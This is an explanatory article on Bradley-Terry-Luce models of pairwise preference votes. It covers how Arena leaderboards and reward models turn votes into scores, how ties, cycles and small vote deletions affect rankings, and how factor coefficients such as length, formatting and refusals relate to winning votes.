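# Bradley-Terry-Luce models of pairwise preference votes and what their factor coefficients show about why people prefer one response to another

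## Votes, scores and factors

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model that turns judgements that one thing is better than another into a numerical score for each thing compared. It was first applied to chess players. Researchers and companies now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. People read two responses and pick the better one, and the BTL model turns many such picks into a ranking. An extension of the BTL model also gives numbers to properties of the responses, such as length, formatting or accuracy. Researchers use those numbers to draw conclusions about what people prefer, and sometimes about why.

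### What a vote is

A vote is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) is better, or that the two tie. The best-known public collection of votes comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two language models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor clicks on the better response, "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep chatting first if the opening answers are not enough to decide. The site reveals the names after the vote. Votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

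Chiang and colleagues had voters compare responses rather than grade them because it would be hard for so many different people to share one grading rubric. Two voters who disagree about what deserves 7 out of 10 can still each say which of two responses they prefer. But a vote records only which response won, not why the voter preferred it or how strongly.

By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 language models.

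AI developers also pay annotators to vote between two responses to a prompt, usually with written instructions on what should count as better. Some use another language model as the judge instead. These sources differ in who votes and on what. In figures that Chiang and colleagues compiled, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic held 338,704 conversations from 143 people, all in one language, with responses that averaged 79 tokens (words or pieces of words). The Arena data of January 2024 held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people in 149 languages, with responses that averaged 269 tokens. That is more than two thousand conversations per person in the Anthropic data and fewer than three in Arena's. A finding that people prefer longer responses would therefore describe 143 workers in the Anthropic data, but a large group of self-selected web visitors in Arena's.

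### Ranking language models and training reward models

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that votes have two main uses, and that the BTL model plays a somewhat different part in each. One is the public leaderboard, where the competitors are the language models themselves. All of a model's responses count towards a single score, so there is plenty of data for each score. The paper cites 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or over 26,000 for each.

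The other use is to train a reward model, a neural network that learns from votes to score any response, including those nobody has voted on. Developers then adjust a chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here the competitors are individual responses, and each typically appears in only one comparison. At that rate, a thousand responses yield five hundred votes, too few to estimate a thousand separate scores, so the network must compute each score from the response's text.

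Both uses affect the chatbots people get. The company that runs Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. That is the company's own claim, but it explains why developers want to know what wins votes.

### The BTL formula

The BTL model assigns each competitor a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

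P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A competitor of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 in 75% of votes. Most analysts work with the logarithm of the strength, and "score" will mean that logarithm from here on. With *d* for A's score minus B's, the same formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its inverse turns a probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10. In the BTL model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second.

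| Score difference (log-odds) | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |

The same increase in log-odds raises the probability of winning by less when a competitor is already far ahead. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises an evenly matched competitor's chance of winning from 50% to 62%, but raises the chance of one that already leads by 2 from 88% to 92%.

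Published leaderboards often multiply log-odds by a constant to get their scores. In chess ratings, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. If Arena's points have the same meaning, the 7-point gap between its top two language models in November 2026 (1,527 and 1,520) is 0.04 in log-odds, a predicted win rate of about 51% for the leader. The leader's 222-point gap over the small model Granite 4.1 8B would give a predicted win rate of about 78%.

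### Where the formula comes from

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula in a paper known in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, which historians date to either 1928 or 1929. He explains at the start that players in the chess tournaments of his day normally met each other equally often, and that organisers ranked them by games won. Counting wins becomes unfair when some players have faced harder opponents than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo wanted to rate players in these unbalanced tournaments, and he tried his method on the New York tournament of 1924. There was little further work in the field for some 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the formula in 1952. Glickman notes that the prominent researchers of that decade did not cite Zermelo's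 paper and may not have known of it. The earliest citation he could find in the field was by the statistician I. J. Good in 1955.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, the L in "BTL", derived the formula in 1959 from a general principle about choice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) sets out the argument. Luce's choice axiom requires that the relative chances of choosing A or B stay the same whatever other options are available. If people who see three responses choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, then without C the axiom keeps A and B in the ratio 5 to 3, so A wins 62.5% of the time. This calculation, A's share divided by the sum of A's and B's shares, is the BTL formula with the original shares as strengths.

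Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention a well-known counterexample to the axiom, the problem of the red bus and the blue bus. A traveller takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. If the traveller treats the two buses alike, the axiom implies that the car's share falls to a third, but a second bus that differs only in colour should hardly change how often the traveller drives.

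Voters comparing pairs never see a third response, so this objection does not apply directly to their votes. A related restriction does apply, because the formula makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. If voters on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their votes.

The BTL formula can also be derived from assumptions about how voters judge. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has one fixed value, that each voter perceives this value with some personal bias, and that she picks the response that looks better to her. The formula follows if the difference between a voter's biases toward the two responses has a logistic distribution across voters. Sun and colleagues add that it also follows if the randomness lies in the comparison and not in the voters. A predicted win rate of 73%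 for response A may therefore mean that 73 voters in 100 consistently prefer A, or that each voter picks A 73% of the time.

### Factors and their coefficients

Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications of paired comparison. A jam maker can learn from scores that recipe A beats recipe B, but not whether the extra sugar is the reason. In 1973 A. Springall extended the model to deal with such questions by writing the logarithm of an item's strength as a weighted sum of its measured properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives this form in its entry *Bradley Terry model*.

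For chatbot responses, a factor is any property that one can name and measure: the number of words, the use of lists, accuracy, a friendly tone. The factor difference is how much more of it one response in a pair has than the other. The coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning that the fitted model associates with one unit of that difference. Fang and colleagues give a general version that keeps a score for each competitor and adds the factors to it:

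log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + coefficient × factor difference + further factors

In an invented example, length has a coefficient of 0.3 per hundred words, and factual errors have one of −0.8 per error. Response A is 200 words longer than B, and the language models that wrote them have equal scores. Length adds 0.6 to the sum, which gives A a predicted 65% chance of winning. If A also contains one more error than B, the sum falls to −0.2 and the chance to 45%. If A's language model also has a score 0.5 higher than B's, the sum rises to 0.3 and the chance to 57%.

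A coefficient's effect in percentage points depends on how close the contest already is, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. The same 200 words that raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 65% in an even contest would raise it from 88% to 93% if the response already led by 2.

Arena uses this extension for what it calls style control, which accounts for stylistic features when computing the ranking. A reward model also uses the logistic formula, but it replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The network can learn patterns that nobody listed as factors, but it has no coefficient for "length" that an analyst could read.

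### Confounders and mediators

A positive coefficient for length means that longer responses won more often in the votes analyzed, with the other listed factors held equal. This can happen even if no voter cares about length.

A confounder is something that affects both of two things that seem connected. Traffic is slower on days when many people carry umbrellas because rain causes both, and handing out umbrellas on a dry day would not slow it. With votes, the language model's skill can be a confounder. A more capable model may write responses that are both longer and more accurate. If people vote for accuracy but the analyst has measured only length, the analysis will attribute those votes to length. The usual remedy is to include the confounder in the statistical model, so that the comparison is between responses of equal accuracy.

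A mediator is something through which one thing affects another. If a pupil goes to bed late and does badly in a test because she is tired, tiredness is the mediator. A teacher who compared only equally tired pupils might wrongly conclude that bedtime makes no difference. Similarly, extra length may leave room for a worked example, which voters may like. If the analyst adds "contains a worked example" to the model, the coefficient for length shrinks, even though length made the example possible.

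Adding a factor to the model to remove a confounder's influence can hide a real effect if the factor is a mediator. To tell whether a factor is a confounder or a mediator, we need to know something about how the responses were written, as well as the votes.

### Three meanings of "why"

"Why do people prefer this response?" can be a question about prediction, the effect of a change, or what voters had in mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that having a bulleted list has a coefficient of 0.4 relative to having no list.

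Readers can use the coefficient as it is to predict votes. If the model otherwise rates two responses equal and only one has a list, the one with the list should win about 60% of the time. This prediction applies to prompts, voters and responses like those in the data, and it holds whether or not the list itself affects the votes.

A developer deciding whether to make a chatbot write more lists needs to know whether more people would vote for a response if its paragraphs were turned into a list and its content stayed the same. They might not, even if the coefficient for lists is positive, because the language models that write more lists may also give better advice. To answer the question, the developer must either argue that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model includes every important confounder, or make the change and collect new votes.

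An experiment can show that lists win votes without revealing the reasons voters had in mind. A coefficient of 0.4 for lists could arise whether every voter noticed the list or none did. A voter who chose the response with the list may say, when asked, that it was more accurate. She may have checked the facts, or the list may have made the text look careful without her noticing that she was responding to the layout. To learn about reasons, researchers have to ask voters for them and then judge how well people can report what influenced them.

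## Turning votes into scores

Suppose people vote on three language models, A, B and C. A beats B in 70 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 78 of 100. Under the BTL formula, the first result implies that A's score is ln(70/30), or 0.85, higher than B's. The second implies that B's score is ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than C's. Before rounding, these gaps add up to 1.25, which means A should beat C in 77.8% of votes, close to the actual 78%. Real votes rarely fit together this well, so analysts need a rule for choosing one set of scores when different pairs imply different gaps.

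### Maximum likelihood

The usual rule is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. For any set of scores, the BTL formula gives a probability for each of the 300 votes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, on the assumption that no vote influences another. The product is a minute number, so analysts add up logarithms instead:

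log-likelihood = sum, over all votes, of ln P(the winner of that vote wins)

If A, B and C have the same score, every vote has a probability of 0.5, and the log-likelihood of the 300 votes is 300 × ln 0.5 = −207.9. The log-likelihood is highest, at −181.1, when A scores 0.85 above B and B scores 0.41 above C. Adding the same number to all three scores does not change the log-likelihood, so the analyst can choose any zero point.

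At the maximum, each competitor's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A won 148 of its 200 votes. The fitted scores give A a 70.1% chance against B and a 77.9% chance against C, which over 100 votes against each predicts 148 wins. When the number of votes per pair is fixed, the scores therefore depend only on each competitor's total wins, not on which opponents it beat.

### The same fit as a logistic regression

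Ordinary statistical software can fit the scores using logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. In the setup Fang and colleagues describe, each vote is a row and each language model is a column. The row has +1 in the column of the language model listed first, −1 in its opponent's column, and 0 in all others. The outcome is 1 if the language model listed first won.

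| Vote | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, A wins | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B against C, C wins | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| A against C, A wins | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the top row, the weighted sum is A's coefficient minus B's. In logistic regression, this sum is the log-odds that the outcome is 1. In the BTL formula, A's score minus B's is the same log-odds, so the fitted coefficients are the scores. Adding a factor such as length takes only one more column, which holds the difference in length between the two responses. The software then estimates the factor's coefficient together with the scores.

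### Zermelo's update

Zermelo had no such software, and found the strengths (the numbers whose logarithms are the scores) by repeating a simple calculation. In each round, every competitor gets a new strength:

new strength of *i* = wins of *i* ÷ sum over opponents *j* of [games between *i* and *j* ÷ (strength of *i* + strength of *j*)]

The denominator is a weighted count of games. A game against a strong opponent adds less to it, so a competitor that wins half its games gets a higher strength if its opponents are strong than if they are weak.

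In the example, all three language models start with a strength of 1. Each game then has a weight of ½, and each language model has played 200 games, so each has a weighted count of 100. The new strengths are 148/100, 90/100 and 62/100. In the next round, A's weighted count is 100/(1.48 + 0.90) + 100/(1.48 + 0.62), or 89.6, and its strength rises to 148/89.6 = 1.65.

| Round | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | Score gap A–B | Score gap B–C |
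|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Final | 1.80 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Zermelo's update can be slow when there are many competitors. In 2023 M. E. J. Newman rearranged the same equation into a different update, which Fang and colleagues describe as much faster in a variety of settings. In the example, Newman's update comes within 0.02 of the final gaps after two rounds, while Zermelo's needs five. Newman's version works reliably only if the program updates the strengths one at a time, because they may never settle if it updates them all together.

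### Elo points

On the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. In the example, A leads B by 148 points, and B leads C by 71.

To get its published numbers, Arena multiplies each score by 400, adds 1,000, and shifts the whole list so that the reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula. It matches the chess scale only if the scores are logarithms to base 10. With natural logarithms, the same formula would make A's lead over B 341 points instead of 148. To convert a leaderboard gap into a win rate, readers therefore have to know which logarithm the scores use.

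Elo is also a method of calculating ratings. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, more if the win was unlikely. A player who had a 30% chance and wins gains more than twice as much as one who had a 70% chance. Each adjustment is a small step towards a higher BTL likelihood, based on that game alone. Arena first used this method, then switched to fitting all the votes at once, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, which makes sense for a chess player whose skill changes but not for a language model that stays the same.

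### When there is no finite score

Suppose instead that A had won all 100 of its votes against B and all 100 against C. However high A's score is, raising it further makes these wins more probable. For the 100 wins over B, the log-likelihood is −12.7 if A leads by 2, −0.7 if A leads by 5, and −0.005 if A leads by 10. It keeps rising toward zero as the lead grows, but never reaches a maximum. Software will still report a score for A, but that score depends on when the program stops iterating.

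According to Fang and colleagues, the mathematician Lester Ford worked out in 1957 exactly when maximum likelihood gives a single finite answer. However we divide the competitors into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. The condition fails if one competitor has never lost. It also fails if A and D have each beaten the other but neither has lost to anyone else, because their scores then rise together without limit. If two sets of language models have never met, the votes don't determine the gap between the sets. Adding a new language model to a ranking breaks the condition until that model has both won and lost.

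A common remedy is to penalise very large scores or add a few imaginary votes. This makes the scores finite, but in extreme cases they depend largely on the size of the penalty or the number of imaginary votes the analyst chooses. If A and B were the only competitors and A had won all 100 votes, adding half a win to each side would give A a lead of 5.3, or 921 Elo points. Adding a whole win to each would give a lead of 4.6, or 802 points.

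### Ties

The BTL formula doesn't account for ties, but voters often choose them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 language models, and 20.4% were ties.

Some analysts discard ties, and others count each tie as half a win for each side. Arena does the equivalent by counting each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss. The doubling does not affect the scores, but treating the doubled rows as separate votes would make the margins of error about 29% too small.

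Statisticians have also extended the formula to predict ties. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a voter declares a tie if the difference she perceives between the responses is below some threshold. Davidson's 1970 version stays closer to Luce's choice axiom. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, it sets the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie in the proportions *a* : *b* : ν√(*ab*), where the analyst estimates ν from the votes. Both versions predict more ties between responses of similar strength.

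These treatments can give different gaps for the same votes. Suppose A wins 50 votes against B, loses 30 and ties 20.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead in log-odds | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each | 0.41 | 70 |
| Rao and Kupper | 0.42 | 74 |
| Discard | 0.51 | 89 |
| Davidson | 0.51 | 89 |

On Arena's votes, both older extensions mispredicted ties by more than 10%. They use one tie parameter for all pairs. Ameli and colleagues instead let it vary by pair, calculating each pair's value from numbers specific to its two language models, which cut the error roughly a hundredfold. The choice affected the ranking less. Ameli and colleagues found that the top language models kept their places in every version they compared, though the order further down varied more. A reader can therefore trust the order at the top without knowing how the analyst treated ties, but needs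 to know this to trust the size of the gaps between scores.

Arena also lets voters choose "both are bad." If the analyst counts these votes as ties, two excellent responses and two useless ones have the same effect on the scores.

### Unequal numbers of votes per pair

A site that ranks language models collects more votes on some pairs than on others. Chiang and colleagues show the counts for 12 of Arena's models, which range from 30 votes for one pair to 3,053 for another. Some of this variation is deliberate, because Arena chose pairs according to how much another vote would reduce the uncertainty. A vote between two evenly matched models usually provides more information than one between a strong model and a weak one. In a simulation, this method needed 16,400 votes to reach a certain precision in the scores, compared with 17,200 for random pairing.

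Chiang and colleagues correct for this imbalance by dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability that the site would pick that pair. If the site shows A with B ten times as often as B with C, each vote between A and B counts a tenth as much. The weighted fit estimates the scores that equal numbers of votes on all pairs would give. As votes accumulate, weighted and unweighted fits approach the same scores if the BTL formula holds exactly and different scores if it doesn't, as an example below shows.

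### How precise the scores are

With only 300 votes, the scores of A, B and C are uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 1.20 for A's lead over B, and of 0.07 to 0.75 for B's lead over C. In Elo points, the interval for B's lead over C is about 12 to 130. Four times as many votes would halve the width of these intervals.

The bootstrap also gives an interval. The analyst draws 300 votes at random from the original 300, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. She fits the scores to this new set, then repeats both steps a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. Chiang and colleagues compared a version of the bootstrap with "sandwich" intervals, which use the actual scatter of votes around the predictions instead of the scatter given by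 the BTL formula. They chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples.

Arena's leading language model was 7 points ahead of the next in the ranking described earlier. If 7 points means 0.04 in log-odds, it would take about 9,500 votes between those two alone for a 95% interval to exclude a tie. Votes against other opponents also help, but small leads still need a lot of data to confirm. To avoid overstating what the votes show, Chiang and colleagues also calculated a range of possible ranks for each language model. In a fit to 213,576 votes, GPT-4 Turbo's only possible rank was first, while Mixtral 8x7B could have been anywhere from 4th to 18th.

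### How few votes can change first place

Intervals describe how much scores would vary if chance had produced a different sample of votes. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two language models, deleted the most influential votes, and fitted the scores again to check whether the order had changed. The method can miss a small set of votes that would change the order, but any set it reports does change it.

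Surprising results affect BTL scores more than expected ones. If a language model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting just two moved GPT-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much weaker language models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

| Data | Deleted | Total | Share |
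|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
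| MT-Bench, human voters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-Bench, the most robust of these, has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. Huang and colleagues think this is probably why its ranking is harder to overturn. But basketball games aren't decided by votes, and deleting 0.015% of them still changes the top team. This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the difference, which is how close the leaders are. If a language model has about 5,000 votes, deleting two surprising losses raises its score by only about 0.3 Elo points. A change of leader after two deletions therefore mostly shows that the top two were almost level. MT-Bench compared only six language models, and its leader may have been further ahead.

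The number of votes an analyst must delete to change the leader also depends on how they treat ties. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, Huang and colleagues discarded ties and had to delete nine of the remaining 39,716 votes.

Reporting ranks with intervals does not fully remove the problem. Huang and colleagues found rankings in which the intervals put one language model alone in first place, but deleting a small fraction of the votes made it share first place. Checking for this took them under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes, so there is little reason to publish a ranking without doing it.

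### Whether one score per language model is enough

The BTL model assumes that a single score can describe how each language model does against every opponent. The 129 language models that Ameli and colleagues studied form 8,256 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate. The BTL model describes all those win rates with only 128 score gaps.

Multiplying odds sometimes predicts win rates very well. In the win rates that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of votes, and the older version beat Mistral 7B in 80%. Multiplying the odds from these two results predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mistral 7B in 89% of votes, and it won 90% of the 144 votes between them.

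Now change the opening example so that C beats A in 78 of 100 votes. A still beats B in 70 and B still beats C in 60, so the preferences form a cycle. Maximum likelihood gives C the highest score, 0.35 above A, with A 0.03 above B. The predictions are poor for every pair:

| Pair | Actual win rate | BTL prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 51% |
| B against C | 60% | 41% |
| C against A | 78% | 59% |

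Even with a million votes on each pair, the scores would still predict that A and B are almost evenly matched, and the intervals around them would be very narrow. Sandwich intervals are still valid here, but only as a measure of how precisely we know the best-fitting BTL scores, however badly those scores fit.

The example also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle behind Luce's choice axiom. If we fit only the votes between A and B, A leads by 0.85. Adding C reduces the lead to 0.03, although the votes between A and B haven't changed. In the original example, adding C leaves the lead at 0.85.

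When the BTL formula is wrong, the ranking can also depend on which pairs the site shows. The next table has the same win rates as the cycle, but different numbers of votes.

| Votes on A–B | Votes on B–C | Votes on C–A | Fitted order and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | C leads A by 0.35, A leads B by 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | C leads A by 0.02, A leads B by 0.72 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | B leads C by 0.29, C leads A by 0.02 |
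| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | C leads B by 0.77, B leads A by 0.34 |

Voters with the same preferences produce three different rankings. Weighting the votes as Chiang and colleagues do would give the top row in every case. The weighting stops the site's choice of pairs from affecting the scores, but the choice of competitors still affects them. If the site adds a language model that B beats unusually often, B's position improves.

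Cycles this strong may be rare among language models. Chiang and colleagues' win rates contain a weaker cycle, in which Mixtral 8x7B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 51% of votes, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1 in 51%, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral in 52%. Each pair received between 351 and 869 votes, so chance alone could easily produce majorities this small. To check whether a BTL model is adequate, an analyst can compare its predicted win rate for each pair with the actual rate and see whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

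### Ranking without the BTL formula

If the formula fits badly, another option is to define the score directly from win rates. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works with several such definitions. The simplest is the Borda score, a competitor's average win rate against all the others. In the cycle, C's Borda score is 59%, A's is 46% and B's is 45%. The order is the same as in the BTL fit with equal votes, but C's higher Borda score does not imply that C would beat B.

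Rank centrality defines scores another way, using an imaginary person who keeps switching between language models and is more likely to move to one that often beats her current one. A language model's score is the long-run share of time she spends on it. The method can also produce BTL-type scores by finding the scores that best fit the log-odds for all the pairs.

To estimate any of these scores, Frauen and colleagues first train a machine-learning program to predict, for each prompt, how likely each language model is to beat each of the others. Because the program's mistakes would otherwise carry over into the scores, they then correct the predictions with the actual votes, giving more weight to votes on pairs that the site rarely shows. In simulations, where the true scores were known, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 5% to 20% of the time without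 the correction and 85% to 97% of the time with it.

When Frauen and colleagues simulated votes that followed the BTL formula exactly, this more flexible method was less accurate than one that assumed the formula. It was more accurate when the votes did not follow the formula. The method also needs votes on every kind of pair and prompt. If the site almost never shows a certain pair, the few votes on that pair get very large weights and the scores become unstable.

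On Arena votes for 20 language models and 32,980 prompts, the different definitions gave rankings largely similar to an earlier published one. The BTL-type scores differed from it more than the Borda and rank-centrality scores did. None of these rankings is known to be correct, so the comparison shows that the definition matters but not which one is best. The analyst still has to relate wins to factors, because even a better ranking would not by itself explain the votes.

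### Scores from a neural network

In the votes that train a reward model, a response typically appears only once, so it has either won or lost its only comparison. Ford's condition therefore fails, and fitting a separate score to each response would give every score a value of plus or minus infinity.

A reward model avoids this because the same network scores every response, so a vote about one pair also affects the scores of similar responses elsewhere. Fang and colleagues point out that this is why it does not matter that responses to different prompts are never compared with each other.

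Training uses the same likelihood as before. For each vote, the network scores both responses, and the logistic function turns the difference into a probability that the actual winner wins. If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.7, that probability is 62%. Training then adjusts the network to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's, and the adjustment is larger when the probability is lower. The network still gives each response to a prompt a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle any better than a table of scores can.

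Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need the BTL formula. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses needs the scores only to put them in the right order, so the sizes of the gaps do not matter. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 1 and 8. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a simpler alternative, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and to use the predictions as scores. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups and found that classifiers could match BTL reward models.

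The argument is strongest when the developer uses the scores only to pick the best response. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much better one response scores than another, so widening some gaps can change what a chatbot learns.

The sizes of the gaps matter even more for measuring how much a factor counts. If an extra hundred words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, the analyst can convert that into a predicted change in votes. An increase of 0.3 in a score that only gets the order right doesn't show whether length matters a little or a lot.

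## Choosing and measuring the factors

To include a factor in the BTL model, an analyst needs to know how much the two responses in each vote differ on that factor. She can measure length by counting words, but someone has to read both responses to judge their friendliness. If voters respond to a property she hasn't thought of, she has to discover it before she can measure it.

### Counting surface properties

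A short program can count words, headings, list items or emojis. It gives the same answer every time, takes almost no computing power even for a million votes, and does not need data on which response won.

Counts can also predict outcomes fairly well. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) tests models that predict which of two replies changed the poster's mind. A model that used only the number of words was right for 59.3% of 800 pairs. The most accurate model tested used 3,205 features that other researchers had designed by hand, and was right for 63.8%.

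Even a factor that can be counted requires a choice of scale. In a raw word count, the step from 50 to 150 words is the same size as the step from 900 to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the first step is about ten times as large. A bigger problem is that a count may miss the property readers care about. Ten list items can be clear instructions or a chopped-up paragraph, and no simple count measures accuracy.

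### Labels from a language model

For properties that require reading, the analyst can write a definition and have a language model apply it. The model can grade each response separately, for example from 0 to 5, or compare two responses and pick the one with more of the property.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes both options and mainly uses comparisons. The language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models often favour a text for its position in the prompt. The method keeps only the judgements that agree. A BTL fit then turns these into a score for each text on that property, so the BTL model can measure a factor as well as estimate its coefficient.

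The evidence that comparing works better than grading is mixed. Arnaudo and colleagues scored the ChangeMyView replies on the same 16 features both ways. Grades predicted the successful reply in 62.1% of pairs and comparisons in 61.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Comparisons did keep the features more distinct. The 16 features varied along about eight independent dimensions when the model compared replies, and six to seven when it graded them.

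The main advantage of labelling is that an analyst can test a specific idea, such as whether voters prefer a warmer tone. But the labeller can make mistakes, and errors in one factor's labels can distort the coefficients of other factors as well as its own. To check the labels, it helps to have people label a few hundred of the same pairs and see how often they agree with the labelling model.

### Discovering factors from the responses

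An analyst who lists only the factors she suspects will not find the others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead let a program find the ways in which paired responses differ, and then check which differences predict votes. They studied seven datasets, including these five:

- Arena votes.
- PRISM, in which people discussed values and controversial topics with 21 language models.
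- Community Alignment, in which a single language model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values.
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's votes on helpfulness and harmlessness.
- Pairs of Reddit comments, where upvotes determine the winner.

They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, so their results do not show how much accuracy counts.

Movva and colleagues first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then subtract response B's embedding from response A's. The result contains information about how the responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly.

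They therefore train a sparse autoencoder without using the votes. This small neural network compresses the 1,536 differences into 32 numbers and rebuilds the original differences from them as closely as possible. On average, only about four of the 32 numbers can be non-zero for any pair, which pushes the network to use each number for one recognisable kind of difference, such as one response refusing and the other complying. Each number is a feature. A positive value means A has more of it, a negative value means B does, and zero means the feature plays no part in that pair.

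The second step describes the features in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature has a large value and writes a short description of what separates the responses. It does this five times with different examples. To test each description, a smaller version of GPT-5 reads 300 new pairs and marks which response fits the description better, or neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the best description, and drop the feature if chance could explain the correlation.

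On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 when principal component analysis, an older way of compressing data, replaced the autoencoder. But the test is not very demanding, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The mean fidelity was 0.33, and a correlation of that size means the marks account for about 11% of the variation in the feature. Even perfect marks would not reach 100%, because they record only which response has more of the feature, not how much more. Still, the descriptions are loose guides to what the features measure.

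The third step brings in the votes. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

log-odds that A wins = constant + coefficient × feature + length coefficient × difference in words

The equation includes length because many features, such as detailed explanations, tend to come with longer responses. It includes no other features and no scores for the language models that wrote the responses. Each coefficient is therefore adjusted for length, but not for differences in how capable the models are.

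They also report a win-rate change, which is the predicted win rate when A has more of the feature minus the rate when B has more. In the Arena votes, 22 features had a description that passed, and seven of those predicted votes reliably. These four had some of the largest effects:

| Feature | Win-rate change | Share of pairs where it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 points | 45% |
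| Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |

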